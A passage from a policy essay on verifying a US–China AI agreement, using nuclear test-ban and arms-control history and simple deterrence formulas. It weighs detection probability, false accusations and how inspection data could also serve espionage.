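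Any nuclear explosion would breach the ban, but under Nitze's standard it also matters what China could have gained from one. According to the National Academy of Sciences study that Liang cites, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs. The range of 60 to 600 tonnes includes both kinds of test, so even someone who accepts the accusation can't tell from the tremors how much the violation mattered.

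The treaty allows consultations and on-site inspections to investigate such a case, but only once the treaty is in force. Nine more countries have to ratify it first, including the United States and China. American officials have raised the suspected tests in confidential talks with China, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). By October the United States was also pushing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

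Technical work has continued too. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice on-site inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

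### How likely detection has to be

A verifier can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. As in the earlier discussion of secret AI projects, a rational state complies if its likely loss from cheating outweighs its likely gain. Let p be the chance that it gets caught, G what it gains if it escapes, and C what it loses if it is caught. It then complies if pC is greater than (1 − p)G, which means:

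p > G/(G + C)

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Cost of getting caught (C) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | More than 20% |
| 20 | 4 | More than 83% |
| 100 | 4 | More than 96% |
| 100 | 400 | More than 20% |

The top row might describe a few extra missiles, which would add little to a large arsenal but cause a serious crisis if anyone found them. An AI lead that let one country permanently dominate its rivals would be worth far more, so the required probability would approach 100% unless the penalty grew too. The bottom row shows that a penalty 100 times larger would return the required probability to 20%. But other countries would have to be willing and able to impose that penalty, and a state with a decisive lead might be too strong to punish.

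Governments often hesitate to punish even ordinary violations. In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé argued, in a passage DiNanno quoted in his Geneva speech, that the political and military consequences after a violation comes to light are what count. Dewey complained that the United States took about 18 months to notice the Krasnoyarsk radar and that it then argued about how to respond. If a state in the top row expects to be punished for only half of its detected violations, the required detection probability rises from 20% to 33%. If it expects to be punished for one in ten, the required probability is 71%.

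The formula also assumes that a state gains nothing if it gets caught. That is too optimistic for AI, because a developer may finish a model and copy it before inspectors arrive. If a state keeps a share k of its gain after detection, the condition becomes:

p > G/[(1 − k)G + C]

With G = 20 and C = 4, deterring a state that could keep a tenth of its gain after being caught would require a 91% chance of detection. If the state could keep more than a fifth, even certain detection would not deter it.

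Verification can also reduce G, the state's gain from cheating. Nitze mostly argued this, since he expected untested missiles to be worth little to the Soviet Union. Chip accounting and searches might likewise hold a secret AI project to around 1% of the world's computing power. If everyone else kept developing AI openly, a project that small would probably fall behind and gain the state little. If the agreement froze lawful development, the secret project would only have to overtake systems that had stopped improving, and could get closer every year as its algorithms improved. A strict freeze may therefore need better verification than a slowdown, even though it is easier to define.

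### Missed violations and false accusations

Inspectors can catch more cheats by acting on weaker evidence, but they will also accuse more honest states. A 500-tonne explosion in hard rock causes a tremor of roughly magnitude 4. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. If the CTBTO investigated every tremor above 2.75 instead of every tremor above 4, it would have about 18 times as many to explain, nearly all of them natural.

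False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an honest state has a chance f of paying the penalty anyway, it has less to lose by cheating, and the detection probability has to satisfy:

p > (G + fC)/(G + C)

With G = 1 and C = 4, a 10% chance of wrongful punishment raises the requirement from 20% to 28%, and a 50% chance raises it to 60%.

How much evidence a government should demand before it acts depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let F be the cost of acting against an innocent state and M the cost of ignoring a real violation. Acting is better on average once the probability of a violation exceeds:

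F/(F + M)

If accusing an innocent state is as bad as missing a violation, a government should act when a violation is more likely than not. If missing a violation is 20 times worse, it should act when the probability of a violation reaches about 5%, even though 19 out of 20 states accused on evidence of that strength would be innocent. A government that fears a rival could gain a decisive lead in AI might weigh the two mistakes this way.

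But F should not be treated as small if a false accusation could destroy the agreement and restart the race. The Chinese test dispute carries a similar risk. China says the United States invented the accusation as an excuse to resume its own tests, and Osugi warns that resumed American testing could lead other countries to test too.

This is another reason to match the response to the evidence. If the probability of a violation is 5%, inspectors could reasonably ask for a data centre's logs, which would be a small burden on an innocent state.

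### What else an inspector learns

Giving inspectors more access can reduce both kinds of mistake, but a rival could use what its inspectors learned to gain an advantage in a later crisis or war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work Daley summarises, argue that this transparency-security tradeoff is why arms control is so rare.

An agreement is possible only if the least access the verifier needs is no more than the most the inspected state can safely allow. If the verifier needs to inspect 30 sites and the inspected state can safely open 40, they can settle on a number in between. If the inspected state can safely open only 20, no number will satisfy both, even if each would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

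The dispute over Soviet missile tests shows how the same data can serve both verification and military planning. Soviet missiles radioed measurements to the ground during test flights, and American antennas picked them up. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's SIPRI book, explains that the United States needed this data to estimate how heavy a load each missile could carry, which the 1979 SALT II agreement limited. The data also helped it estimate the missiles' accuracy, which the agreement did not limit but military planners badly wanted to know.

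The Soviet Union began encrypting its signals in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much the Americans could intercept. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, and by 1984 Reagan was accusing Moscow of breaking that rule. Photographic satellites caused less trouble, although they also helped each side choose targets. The Soviet Union had dropped its objections to them in 1963, probably because it wanted to use its own. Satellites were also harder to thwart than radio interception, since a state could encrypt its signals fairly easily but had to attack or evade a satellite.

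A data centre's records would also reveal a great deal. Daley gives the example that even regular reports containing only totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips were unavailable could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such records with satellite images, hiring and publications to work out when the next model was due. It could also store the records and analyse them again years later with better AI, so a state has to consider what they might reveal in future too.

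### How the two problems feed each other

Daley's central argument is that the problems described by Coe, Vaynman and Gallagher make each other worse in AI. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement then use this doubt to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of espionage.

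Daley concludes that improving an AI monitor can leave less room for an agreement. A system that is better at finding forbidden training runs in a set of records is probably also better at extracting secrets from them, so the inspected state may respond by handing over less.

Daley proposes two ways to slow this cycle. The first is for engineers to design each monitoring system to keep evidence of compliance separate from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this filterability, and admits that nobody knows whether it can work against a hostile government. The second is for countries to test methods of evasion together, agreeing beforehand on what they are testing and publishing how uncertain the results are. An opponent who then claimed that a method of evasion made the agreement worthless would have to address the test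 results.

Daley describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure its strength, and in 1987 the standard fell instead of rising. On 22 July Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on INF missiles. Dewey reports that on 24 August the Reagan administration dropped its demand for permanent monitoring of several kinds of missile facility and asked for short-notice visits to fewer sites. The final treaty kept permanent monitoring at one factory in each country. A total ban was easier to check than a limit, so the United States could accept less access. Negotiators on AI might slow Daley's cycle in the same way, by choosing rules that inspectors can check without learning much else.

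### Can AI verification be adequate?

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that imperfect verification can be enough. It should make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each country is better off complying. Wagman thinks the United States and China could agree on this much without trusting each other, because neither would benefit from losing control of AI.

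Daley's argument for optimism is that a large training run needs many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, so it may leave evidence before the model is finished. Daley also describes a less demanding agreement, under which states could still carry out large runs but would declare them and allow monitoring. A secret run would then give a state the advantage of surprise but not a monopoly on powerful models, so the state would gain less by cheating. But Daley accepts that a country expecting its lead to last would have little reason to join.

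The first reason for doubt is the state of the technology. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Singer calls the science of AI verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible, but still wants governments to invest in it. The old objections to the test ban also apply. A violation may be too small to identify, and a powerful state may escape punishment even when others detect its violation.

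Better instruments would not remove the political obstacles. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering", although Singer thinks its position may change if Chinese companies see dangers in their own models. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's AI progress to get a deal that restrains both countries. If they are right, even perfect monitoring would not produce an agreement unless China could accept the terms.

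The two camps also disagree about timing. Wagman wants governments to agree now on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause before AI becomes dangerous. These might include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does on its own or an unusual rise in computing use. Doubters can reply that a government may miss or dispute the signs, and that a state caught after training ends may already have copied the model.

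Larger forbidden runs give inspectors more time. With the 20% monthly chance of detection assumed earlier, one month of inspection is enough to deter a state with little to gain, which requires a 20% chance of detection. Deterring a state with a great deal to gain requires an 83% chance, which takes just over eight months to reach. A run of 10^27 operations on 32,000 hidden H100s would last a year, leaving some time to respond, but a run of 10^24 operations on the same chips would take about nine hours. Wagman's approach could therefore work against the largest secret runs, though the doubters could still be right about small ones.

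Verification systems take time to develop. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley takes this as evidence that scientists can make progress before governments agree, but thinks there is far less time to do so with AI. Secret projects will also become harder to find as training needs less compute. Daley wants laboratories, chipmakers and security experts to start testing now, in short cycles, and countries to run their own exercises if joint ones are not yet possible.
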